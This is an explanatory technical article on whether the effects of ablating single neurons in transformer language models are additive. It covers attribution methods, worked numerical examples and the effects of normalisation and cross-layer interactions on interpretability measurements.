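# The narrow-width approximation as a test of whether the causal effects of single neurons add up

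## Neurons, interventions and what it means for effects to add

Researchers who study language models often measure how much a small part of a model matters by removing it. They pick one neuron, a single number among the hundreds of thousands that the model computes for each word, set it to zero, and measure how far some score of the model's behaviour falls. Suppose that removing neuron A lowers the score by 2 and removing neuron B lowers it by 3. If the effects add, removing both lowers it by 5. Methods that score each neuron separately usually assume that effects add, at least approximately. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested this assumption on pairs of neurons in four models. They framed the test with the narrow-width approximation, which physicists use to split a calculation about a short-lived particle into independent factors.

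### The residual stream and its neurons

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the token "Paris" should score higher than "Rome".

At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token itself. A few dozen layers then update this vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

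Neurons belong to the feed-forward block. Many current open models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all have it, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Each neuron in such a block has two vectors of input weights, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u. If h is the block's input, which is the residual stream after a rescaling step known as normalisation, the neuron's activation is

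a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. SiLU(x) is x times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x, so a strongly negative g · h shuts the gate and leaves the activation close to zero. For example, a neuron's gate might open when the text mentions French landmarks.

A neuron's activation is one number, while the residual stream is a vector with thousands of entries. The block's output matrix has one column for each neuron, and the neuron adds its activation times that fixed column to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The prompt changes how much of the column is added but not the column's direction. The block's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Qwen3-4B, the open-weight model that Liu and colleagues studied in most detail, has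 36 layers of 9,728 such neurons, or 350,208 in total.

In the additivity test, neurons are the hidden activations just before a block's output matrix. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) also applies the word to the entries of the block's output vector, after that matrix has mixed the hidden activations together. The choice affects the size of circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts that carry a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, and found circuits about 100 times smaller with hidden activations than with block outputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at the scale of a whole model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations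 on each pass raised the prediction error of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a small group of neurons carries a given behaviour.

### The logit gap

After the last layer and one more normalisation, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. The result for each token is its logit, the raw score that the model later turns into a probability. The logit gap, F, is the score of one set of next tokens minus the score of another. For the landmark prompt it can be as simple as

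F = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses this pair as an example and recommends logit differences, partly because they also reveal components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Liu and colleagues average the logits over a few tokens on each side, since an answer can begin in more than one way.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, so the gap is one too:

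F = d · h_final + b

Here d is the row for "Paris" minus the row for "Rome", and b is a constant that is zero in models without bias terms. F is therefore a linear function of the final hidden state, so if two changes to that state shift F by 2 and by 3 separately, together they shift it by exactly 5.

Neurons sit further back, so their effects need not add, even though the residual stream is a sum and F is linear. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. At any depth, the stream is the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. But altering one early term also changes the later ones, because later blocks compute their outputs from the altered stream, through gates and normalisation steps that are not linear. The sum correctly describes one finished run, but finding out what a run with a piece missing will produce takes an experiment.

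Which neurons matter also depends on the choice of F. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a single neuron that they could turn up or down to switch the top answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas") in most cases. A neuron that raised the logits of all capital cities equally would strongly affect the gap between "Austin" and "Texas" but have no direct effect on the gap between "Paris" and "Rome".

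### Removing a neuron, or replacing its value

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation, most simply with zero, and rerunning the model. Liu and colleagues zero the neuron's column in the output matrix, which is equivalent to setting its activation to zero.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that setting neurons to it can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Mean ablation instead replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a collection of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on a different prompt. Both keep the model closer to its normal range and remove only the information that varies from prompt to prompt. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every sentence about a city, mean ablation over those sentences leaves it at 5, while zero ablation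 changes it to 0.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on circuits built from neurons and found correlations between 0.80 and 1.00 across its measures. This suggests that the choice between the two methods has little effect on which circuits rank as most important. It is weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter for additivity, since two methods can rank circuits alike and still disagree about whether the effects of a circuit's neurons add up.

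Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In the capitals example, the experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then reruns one of them with some neurons held at their values from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying Eiffel Tower values into the Colosseum run tests whether those neurons are sufficient to restore "Paris". Copying Colosseum values into the Eiffel Tower run, which amounts to resample ablation, tests whether they are necessary for "Paris". The two tests can disagree if, for example, either of two neurons can supply the information that the landmark is French. Ablating one of them does almost nothing, so a test of necessity would miss both, although restoring either one would be enough.

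That imaginary pair also breaks additivity, as two effects near zero sum to nearly zero and the loss of both neurons is large.

### Effects, interactions and ε

Mueller and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the measured quantity in a normal run minus the same quantity in the altered run. Applied to the logit gap and a set S of neurons, that gives

E(S) = F(untouched model) − F(model with S ablated)

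with zero as the replacement value unless stated otherwise. A positive effect means that the neurons were holding F up. Additivity is the claim that for every set S, E(S) equals the sum of the effects of its members, each measured alone.

For two neurons the shortfall or excess is their interaction:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

The sign carries information, so it stays. The pairwise violation, ε, drops it and expresses the interaction as a fraction of the joint effect:

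ε(A, B) = |I(A, B)| / |E(A and B)|

Suppose a model's F starts at 8 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Removing only A lowers F to 6, an effect of 2, and removing only B lowers it to 5, an effect of 3. The effect of removing both has to be measured separately, because the two single results place no limit on it.

| F with both removed | Joint effect | Interaction | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
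| 2 | 6 | +1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0.25 |

If F is 3, the effects add. If F is 2, removing both neurons has a larger effect than the sum of the single effects, as happens when each neuron can partly make up for the loss of the other. If F is 4, removing both has a smaller effect than the sum. This can happen when A responds to the landmark and B, in a later layer, responds to what A added and promotes "Paris". Removing A also removes part of B's contribution, so the sum of the single effects counts that part twice.

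The interactions in the last two rows are the same size, but ε differs because the joint effect in the denominator differs. When a pair's joint effect is close to zero, for example because one neuron raises F and the other lowers it by almost as much, ε can be very large even if the interaction is tiny.

### Why a ranked list of neurons depends on additivity

Methods for studying neurons typically rank them. A researcher scores every neuron, then removes or amplifies the top 50 as a group. Working with groups is hard to avoid because, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

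But n neurons have 2^n possible subsets. For 50 neurons that is more than a thousand trillion, far too many to test. If effects add, measuring the 50 neurons individually is enough to calculate the effect of removing any subset. If they don't, those measurements give only the effect of removing each neuron alone. Choosing the neurons with the largest individual effects may then miss the strongest pair. In the last row of the table, A and B have a joint effect of 4. If a third neuron, C, has an effect of only 1.5 but no interaction with B, removing B and C lowers F by 4.5, more than removing A and B, the two highest-ranked neurons.

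*How to use and interpret activation patching* advises that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits. That may well be right as a rule of thumb, but there are clear exceptions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eleven attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that help the small model GPT-2 choose the correct name to complete a sentence. Some of these heads are backups, whose contribution depends on whether the primary heads are working. The effects of removing each head alone summed to a 0.67 reduction in the model's margin, which was 2.57 before any removal. Removing all eleven together reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice as much. The effects for a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Heads are not neurons, but the contrast is a reason not to test additivity on arbitrary parts of a model and then assume it for the parts that perform the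 task.

Neurons can show what looks like the same pattern. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six neurons involved in putting "an" before a vowel. With nearly all other neurons in the same six layers switched off, the experimenters tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six and measured the damage by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Removing any one neuron left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing one particular pair gave 0.65, and also removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. The paper describes this as "redundant voting".

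These numbers look far from additive, but KL divergence can jump like this even when the neurons' effects on the logit gap add exactly. If a model chooses between two tokens with a logit gap of 4, and each neuron removed lowers the gap by exactly 2, the KL divergence from the untouched model is 0.07 after one removal, 0.60 after two and 2.00 after three. This happens because lowering a large gap barely changes the model's probabilities, while lowering a small one by the same amount changes them much more. The neurons in this example are identical, whereas the real six differed from one another in the larger removals, so the example doesn't rule out a true interaction among them. It does show that a jump in KL divergence is poor evidence of one. Liu and colleagues measure their pairs on the logit gap, which avoids this particular distortion.

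## Why scores for single neurons assume independent contributions

An attribution method divides a model's behaviour among its parts and gives each part a score. Researchers can compute most of the common scores for neurons without assuming anything about how neurons combine. But when they add scores together to predict the effect of removing several neurons at once, they need to assume that ablating one neuron does not change what another contributes. Liu and colleagues state that all attribution methods for neurons share this assumption, which is partly right. If all of them did, a failed additivity test would cast doubt on much more than Liu and colleagues' own method.

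### Single ablation and gradients

The most direct score for neuron i is its ablation effect, E(i), which is measured and so involves no assumption about other neurons. But each neuron needs its own run, so a single prompt on Qwen3-4B would take 350,208 runs. To avoid this, *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that takes less compute, gradient times activation, to search six models for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures.

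The gradient g_i is the rate at which F changes when the neuron's activation a_i moves slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that developers use to train networks, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. A first-order Taylor expansion treats F as if it kept changing at that rate all the way to some other value u:

F(a_i set to u) ≈ F + g_i × (u − a_i)

Setting u to zero and rearranging gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

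E(i) = F − F(a_i set to 0) ≈ g_i × a_i

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 2. Yamamoto and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of the right answer, but the derivation is the same for the logit gap. Attribution patching adapts the formula to activation patching by replacing zero with the neuron's activation on a second prompt.

So far the approximation concerns one neuron, whose effect on F it treats as a straight line. Expanding F for two neurons at once shows where interactions come in:

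E(A and B) ≈ g_A a_A + g_B a_B − ½ H_AA a_A² − ½ H_BB a_B² − H_AB a_A a_B

H_AA is the rate at which A's gradient changes as A's own activation changes. H_AB is the rate at which A's gradient changes as B's activation changes. To second order, everything except the last term is just E(A) + E(B), so the interaction is

I(A, B) ≈ −H_AB a_A a_B

A first-order estimate drops all the H terms, so its prediction for a group is always the sum of its predictions for the members, whatever the network does. The formula also shows that restoring H_AA and H_BB could correct each neuron's score perfectly and still leave the prediction for the pair wrong.

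### Scores that sum to the total

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. The researcher scales all the neurons' activations together, from a baseline up to their actual values, and averages each neuron's gradient along the way. With a baseline of zero, the score is

IG(i) = a_i × (average of g_i as all activations rise from 0 to their actual values)

These scores sum exactly to the difference between F in the untouched model and F with all the neurons at zero. At each point on the path, the rate at which F changes is the sum of each neuron's activation times its gradient, so adding up the changes along the path gives the total change. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) rely on this property, called completeness, to score hidden neurons in image-recognition networks.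 They also write that the effects of single units depend strongly on the activity of other units, so they don't take completeness to mean independence.

Some researchers instead move one component along the path and leave the others unchanged. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this recovers the component's exact patching effect. The method is therefore a slow way to patch one component at a time, and its scores no longer have to sum to the total.

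Shapley values, which come from game theory, add up to the same total but are calculated differently. A neuron's Shapley value is the average drop in F when that neuron is removed, taken over every order in which the neurons can be removed one at a time. The drops in each order add up to the total, so the averages do too.

With two neurons, A goes first in half of the orders, for a drop of E(A), and second in the other half, for a drop of E(A and B) − E(B). The average is

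Shapley(A) = E(A) + ½ I(A, B)

The two neurons thus share their interaction equally. In the earlier example, removing A lowers the Eiffel Tower gap by 2, removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. The Shapley values are 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B, which correctly sum to 6. But removing A lowers the gap by 2 if B is still there and by 3 if it isn't, so A's Shapley value doesn't match the effect of either removal.

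Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of neurons, so researchers use shortcuts, some of which assume that neurons contribute independently. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes one of them, Gradient SHAP, as assuming that features are independent and that the explanation is linear. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues prefer to integrated gradients, also simplifies the network. In its backward pass, it freezes normalisation factors, attention weights and part of each gate at their observed values, as if changing a neuron would not affect them. Where two quantities are multiplied, it splits the credit equally between them. The scores then have the same total at every layer, and RelP needs only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

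### The perturbation-probing score

Liu and colleagues score neurons by comparing two prompts, with two forward passes and no gradients. If neuron n's activation differs by Δa_n between the prompts, what it adds to the residual stream differs by Δa_n times its output column, w_n. Projecting that difference on d, the direction that turns the final state into F, gives the neuron's direct contribution to the change in F:

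s_n = c_n × Δa_n, where c_n = d · w_n

This score was originally written as I, but this report uses s to avoid confusion with the interaction. Suppose c_n is 0.4 and the activation falls from 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt to 1 on the Colosseum prompt. The score is 0.4 × (1 − 6) = −2, so this neuron directly accounts for a fall of 2 in the gap between "Paris" and "Rome".

The coupling c_n has the same role as the gradient in attribution patching, but it covers only the direct path from the neuron to the output. It leaves out the response of later layers and the final normalisation.

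The difference between two finished runs is the sum of the differences in each component's contribution, whether or not the neurons act independently, as long as the sum includes the attention blocks and normalisation is set aside. If an early neuron drives a later one, the later neuron's Δa already reflects that. Independence becomes necessary when s_n is used to predict the effect of intervening on neuron n, because the other neurons' activations must then stay the same.

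The score differs from the effect of an ablation in two more ways. Ablation removes the whole activation, while the score counts only the part that differs between prompts. A neuron at 6 on both prompts therefore scores zero, even though ablating it would directly reduce F by 2.4. Liu and colleagues also combine scores across prompts by taking the root mean square, which is never negative, so the combined scores no longer sum to any change in F.

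### Two small networks: AND and OR

Two toy networks show the difference between scores that sum to the total and scores that predict the effect of removals. Each network has inputs x and y, both equal to 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The AND network computes F = xy, so F is 1 only if both inputs are present. The OR network computes F = x + y − xy, so F is 1 if at least one input is present.

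| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing x alone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing y alone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| ε | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, each input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, each input | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value, each input | ½ | ½ |

For integrated gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for x is y in AND and 1 − y in OR, and both average ½ over this path. For Shapley values, the inputs are switched on one at a time. The second input gets all the credit in AND, and the first gets it all in OR. Averaged over the two orders, each input again gets ½ in both cases.

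Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give identical scores to two networks that behave in opposite ways. Removing x reduces F to zero in AND and leaves it unchanged in OR, so anyone who read the ½ as a prediction that F would halve would be wrong about both. Only the signed interaction distinguishes the networks, because the pairwise violation ε drops the sign.

Gradient times activation fails differently. It matches each neuron's individual effect exactly, because F is linear in x when y is fixed. But its scores sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the true joint effect is 1 in both cases.

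### Is the assumption really shared by all methods?

Liu and colleagues support their claim by citing the papers that introduced integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (a related method that compares activations with a reference) and SHAP (the family of methods based on Shapley values). The claim is wrong about how researchers compute integrated gradients, and an older criticism of the method shows why.

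In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to the function *y* = *ab*, with a baseline of 2 for both inputs. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the score for *a* is about 3.5. If *b* is 100 instead, the score for *a* is about 51. They regard this as a bias, because the value of *b* affects the score for *a*. But if the method treated contributions as independent, the score for *a* would be the same in both cases.

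Their own alternative averages the effect of an input over the values that the other inputs might take, and drops the requirement that scores sum to the total. It still gives x the same score in both toy networks. If y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, switching x from 0 to 1 raises F by ½ on average in both AND and OR.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Predicting the effects of groups from single-neuron scores requires a rule for combining the scores, and the usual rule is addition. Picking the top 50 neurons as a group relies on the same rule, even if nobody writes down a sum. So Liu and colleagues are right about how people tend to use the scores, and their test is relevant to methods well beyond their own.

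### How large the first-order error is

A gradient-based score can misestimate a single neuron's effect, whether or not the effects of different neurons add up. Zhang and Wang measured this error by comparing attribution patching with activation patching in five model families, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 (9 billion). In their main sweeps, they replaced one token in a factual prompt with a random one and tracked the log-probability of the correct next token.

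The error depended heavily on where in the neuron the value was changed. For changes before the neuron's nonlinear step, the median error was 33% to 35% in three models. For changes to the value after that step, which is what "neuron" refers to in the additivity test, the error was 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B.

They also proposed a correction that restores the component's own curvature term, H_AA in the notation above. A second backward pass computes this term without the full matrix of second derivatives. If the patch is large, they split it into several smaller steps and correct each one. In Pythia-410M, the correction cut the error from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons before the nonlinearity, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% for neurons after it. They conclude that plain attribution patching is good enough for neurons after the nonlinearity.

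Their broader explanation is that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. This is hard to reconcile with their own neuron results. The values before and after a neuron's nonlinearity pass through the same later layers, and only that nonlinearity separates them. For neurons, at least, the local nonlinearity seems to cause most of the error.

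The results for attention heads vary more by task. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
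| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works very well for names in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, the improvement is small in every model tested, and the five-step error stays above 30%.

Zhang and Wang correct each component separately, so none of this addresses additivity. They note that patching several components together adds cross terms (H_AB above), which their per-component scores leave out. In the AND network, the cross term is the entire interaction. The curvature for each input alone is zero, so the correction would change nothing.

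One of their results does concern groups of neurons. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they patched a feed-forward block's whole output, which is equivalent to patching all of its neurons at once. Because the output matrix is linear, the first-order estimate for the block is exactly the sum of the first-order estimates for its neurons. That sum had a median error of 45.6%. Correcting the block as a unit, which includes the cross terms between its neurons, reduced the error to 15.7%.

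The contrast with the 4% to 6% for single neurons is large, but the figures come from different models. Interactions could cause it, but so could cancellation. If the neurons' effects largely cancel, small errors in each can become a large error relative to the total.

A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, shows how accurate single-neuron estimates can become. Its method makes 256 real measurements per layer, most of them on the neurons with the largest estimated effects and the rest on a small representative sample. On a given prompt, many of the estimates err in the same direction, so the method shifts every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error.

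In models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, this left a total error of about 0.6% to 1.3% of the summed absolute effects. It was 11% to 26% more accurate than using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. Zhang and colleagues say that accurate single effects don't guarantee a faithful account of a circuit whose parts change together.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared the summed effects of removing single neurons with the effect of removing them together, using real ablations instead of gradients. The experiment covered 50 groups of 100 neurons each in a small reasoning model and measured the model's prediction error on its own reasoning text. Adding up the single-neuron effects gave a predicted fall in error for all 50 groups, but removing a whole group raised the error in 90% of cases. The real effect of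 a group was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The median single effect was only about a quarter of the noise floor, the smallest effect that the setup could distinguish from numerical error. All 50 sums were negative, which suggests a systematic cause, because random errors would have produced sums of both signs. The cause could be a real but tiny tendency shared by most neurons, or a small bias in the arithmetic that grows when 100 measurements are added. In either case, single effects this small are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a group.

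### Scores as a shortlist

Many researchers would reply that they use the scores to narrow hundreds of thousands of neurons down to a few dozen, which they then test directly, and never meant them as predictions. Liu and colleagues, for example, rank the neurons and then use about 150 further forward passes to ablate and patch the top ones as groups. Arora and colleagues also select neurons by score, but judge the resulting circuit by intervening on the original model. They found that about 200 neurons were enough to account for almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. When Yamamoto and colleagues switched off their selected neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, performance on cultural benchmarks fell by up to 30%.

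This reply is good but limited. A group ablation measures the neurons' joint effect, including interactions, so the conclusion about that group doesn't depend on additivity. Both neurons in an AND pair would score high enough to make the shortlist, and the group test would show that removing both has no more effect than removing one.

The weak point is that the shortlist can leave out heads with large effects. Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2's name-choosing task, where one attention head has the seventh-largest true effect but ranks 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of 20 would miss this head, though a longer list or their correction, which moves it up to 12th, solves the problem. But on a task about comparing years, the top 20 heads by attribution patching included only 49% of the true top 20, and the five-step correction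 raised that only to 54%.

Better estimates of single effects can't help detect an OR pair, because each neuron's true single effect is zero. Ranking by ablation or by gradient times activation would put both neurons at the bottom, so neither would be shortlisted for testing. The backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that real models contain components somewhat like this. Integrated gradients with all neurons moving together would give each neuron in the pair a score of ½, enough to shortlist it. This method is therefore safer for shortlisting when redundancy is likely, even though ½ is the wrong estimate of the effect of removing either neuron alone.

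## How removing one neuron changes what another does

Rearranging the definition of an interaction shows what to look for inside the network:

I(A, B) = [E(A and B) − E(A)] − E(B)

The term in brackets is the effect of removing B from a model without A, so the interaction is how much removing A changes B's effect. In the running example, where the single effects are 2 and 3 and the joint effect is 6, removing A increases B's effect from 3 to 4. Removing A must therefore change either what B adds to the residual stream or how strongly that addition affects F.

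### Neurons in the same layer

If neurons A and B are in the same layer, removing A cannot change what B adds to the feed-forward block's output. Liu and colleagues point out that all the neurons in a block compute their activations from the same input. Zeroing A's output column changes the block's output but not its input, so B's activation stays the same. Removing both therefore changes the block's output by exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

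Liu and colleagues then state that the effects on F are exactly additive too. This doesn't follow, because the later layers and the final normalisation, which act on the stream before it reaches F, are nonlinear.

Their conclusion does hold in very simple networks. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer without normalisation, in which each logit is a sum of contributions from separate paths. Nothing nonlinear comes after the feed-forward block, so the effects of its neurons on F add exactly. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) also finds no interaction when only a feed-forward block is ablated and its output goes straight to a linear readout, as in the last layer of a network with no final normalisation. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 models have a final normalisation, as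 *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes, and most of their layers are followed by many others.

An attention head and a neuron in the same layer can also interact. The head writes to the residual stream before the feed-forward block reads from it, so the block's output depends on the head's, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains.

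How much two neurons in one layer interact depends on how curved the path from the block's output to F is. The earlier estimate, I ≈ −H_AB a_A a_B, measures this curvature by the mixed second derivative H_AB at the untouched model. Averaging H_AB over all partial removals of the two neurons, from fully on to fully off, makes the formula exact:

I(A, B) = −a_A a_B × (average of H_AB)

The interaction is zero if either neuron is inactive or if the path is linear. Doubling both activations roughly quadruples the interaction but only doubles the single effects, so ε roughly doubles. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a similar formula for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it. In GPT-2, this interaction grew about linearly as they moved an attention head's output further from its original value, as the formula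 predicts when only one factor changes.

### The final normalisation

The final normalisation is the simplest source of curvature. Apart from a constant, F has the form

F = (d · h) / σ(h)

where h is the stream before normalisation, d now includes the normalisation's learned weights, and σ(h) is the scale by which the normalisation divides. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the same formula for single logits and treats them as linear only while σ(h) is held fixed. In an RMSNorm, σ(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h. The division therefore gives every vector the same length, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes. If one part of the vector shrinks, the rest must grow to fill the space.

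For example, suppose two neurons in the last layer each add 1 to the stream along d, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to d and has length r. Ignoring constant factors, F = x / √(x² + r²), where x is 2 with both neurons, 1 with one and 0 with neither.

| | r = 10 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F with both neurons | 0.196 | 0.894 |
| F with one removed | 0.100 | 0.707 |
| Effect of removing one | 0.097 | 0.187 |
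| Effect of removing both | 0.196 | 0.894 |
| Interaction | +0.003 | +0.520 |
| ε | 0.015 | 0.58 |

With r = 10, the neurons barely affect the length of the vector, so their effects almost add up. With r = 1, the neurons make up most of the vector's length. Removing one neuron then shortens the vector so much that dividing by its length restores most of the loss, and F falls by only 0.19. Removing the second neuron lowers F by another 0.71.

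The example also shows why the average in the exact formula matters. Using only the second derivative at the untouched model would predict an interaction of 0.005 for r = 10, where the exact value is 0.003, and 0.11 for r = 1, where the exact value is 0.52.

Real models are probably closer to the first case, because a stream with thousands of entries holds much more than one behaviour. If the two contributions are equal and small compared with r, ε is at most about three quarters of one contribution divided by r, regardless of how much else already points along d.

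In the Llama-3.1-8B test by Liu and colleagues, same-layer pairs had a small but nonzero average ε of 0.064. Many of those pairs were in the last layer, where no later layer can respond, so the likely causes are the final normalisation and numerical error. A third possible cause is the definition of F, which uses the average logit on each side in their formula but the highest in one caption. Using the highest would make F nonlinear even as a function of the normalised state, because the leading token can change.

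### Neurons that act through the scale

The two neurons in the example write only along d. A neuron can also write at right angles to d, which leaves d · h unchanged but makes h longer and so brings F closer to zero.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues showed that some neurons act mainly by changing the normalisation scale. These "entropy neurons" have large output columns that point in directions the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final state into logits) maps to almost zero. To test this, they mean-ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

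An entropy neuron interacts with every neuron that moves F, because it changes the scale by which the model divides their contributions. Suppose the stream has length 8 without entropy neuron C, and C adds 6 at right angles to the rest, making the length 10. Let d · h be 2, with neuron A supplying half of it, and ignore A's own small effect on the length. F is then 0.2. Removing A lowers F by 0.1, and removing C raises it by 0.05. If the effects added, removing both would lower F by 0.05. Removing both actually lowers it by 0.075, so ε is 0.33. The perturbation-probing score for C would be zero, because C's column has no component along d.

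Later work supports the mechanism but suggests that it doesn't explain everything entropy neurons do. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In those models, ablating entropy neurons changed almost nothing, even though the neurons still wrote to the same directions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested prompts that contradict what a model has learned, and found that ablating entropy neurons switched the model between relying on the prompt and relying on its stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did. Multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token ranks first, so these neurons probably do more than set the scale.

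### Normalising a block's output

Most current models normalise the input of each block. Gemma models also normalise the output before adding it to the stream, so even the exact part of the same-layer argument no longer holds for them. Removing A still leaves B's activation unchanged, but it changes the length of the block's output and therefore the factor that multiplies B's contribution. The arithmetic is the same as for the final normalisation, except that r is now the length of the rest of the block's output. The interaction can be larger than in the final normalisation because a neuron usually makes up a larger share of one block's output than of the whole stream.

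The extra normalisation also distorts scores for single neurons. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that what a Gemma 2 neuron writes is its output column multiplied, entry by entry, by learned weights. The coupling c_n = d · w_n uses the column without those weights. On Gemma models, Liu and colleagues found that it picked out early-layer neurons that did not belong there. Their correction nudges the neuron's activation up and down by a small amount δ and measures F each time:

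corrected c_n = [F(a_n + δ) − F(a_n − δ)] / 2δ

They call this a "dressed propagator", after a term in particle physics, and report that it removes the false positives. It captures the response of everything downstream, including normalisation and later layers, but needs two extra runs for each neuron. Like Zhang and Wang's curvature correction, it improves each neuron's score separately and doesn't account for interactions between neurons.

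### Neurons in different layers

If A is in an earlier layer than B, removing A can change B's activation. Ablating A subtracts a_A w_A from the stream, where w_A is A's output column, and B reads the altered stream. Ignoring the normalisation before B's block, a SwiGLU neuron's activation falls by approximately

a_A × [SiLU′(g · h)(u · h)(g · w_A) + SiLU(g · h)(u · w_A)]

Here g and u are B's gate and "up" vectors, and SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. The first term is the change in B's gate, and the second is the change in what passes through it. Both depend on whether A's column, w_A, points partly along g or u. If w_A is at right angles to both, removing A changes B's activation only by changing the scale of B's input.

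Suppose A's activation is 4, u · w_A is 0.1 and g · w_A is zero. Removing A then lowers B's u · h by 0.4. If B's gate is 2, B's activation falls by 0.8, from 6 to 5.2. If each unit of B's activation adds 0.5 to F, removing A lowers F by 0.4 through B. If A also contributes 1.6 to F directly, the single effects are 2 for A and 3 for B. They sum to 5, but the joint effect is 4.6, because the sum counts the 0.4 twice. The interaction is therefore −0.4, and ε is 0.09.

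When everything after B is linear, the interaction between A and B is minus the part of A's effect that passes through B. It is therefore negative if B relays A's signal and positive if B counteracts it. In a real network, the curvature after B adds another term. Khemais covers both with an exact formula, a double integral over the fractions of the two components that have been removed.

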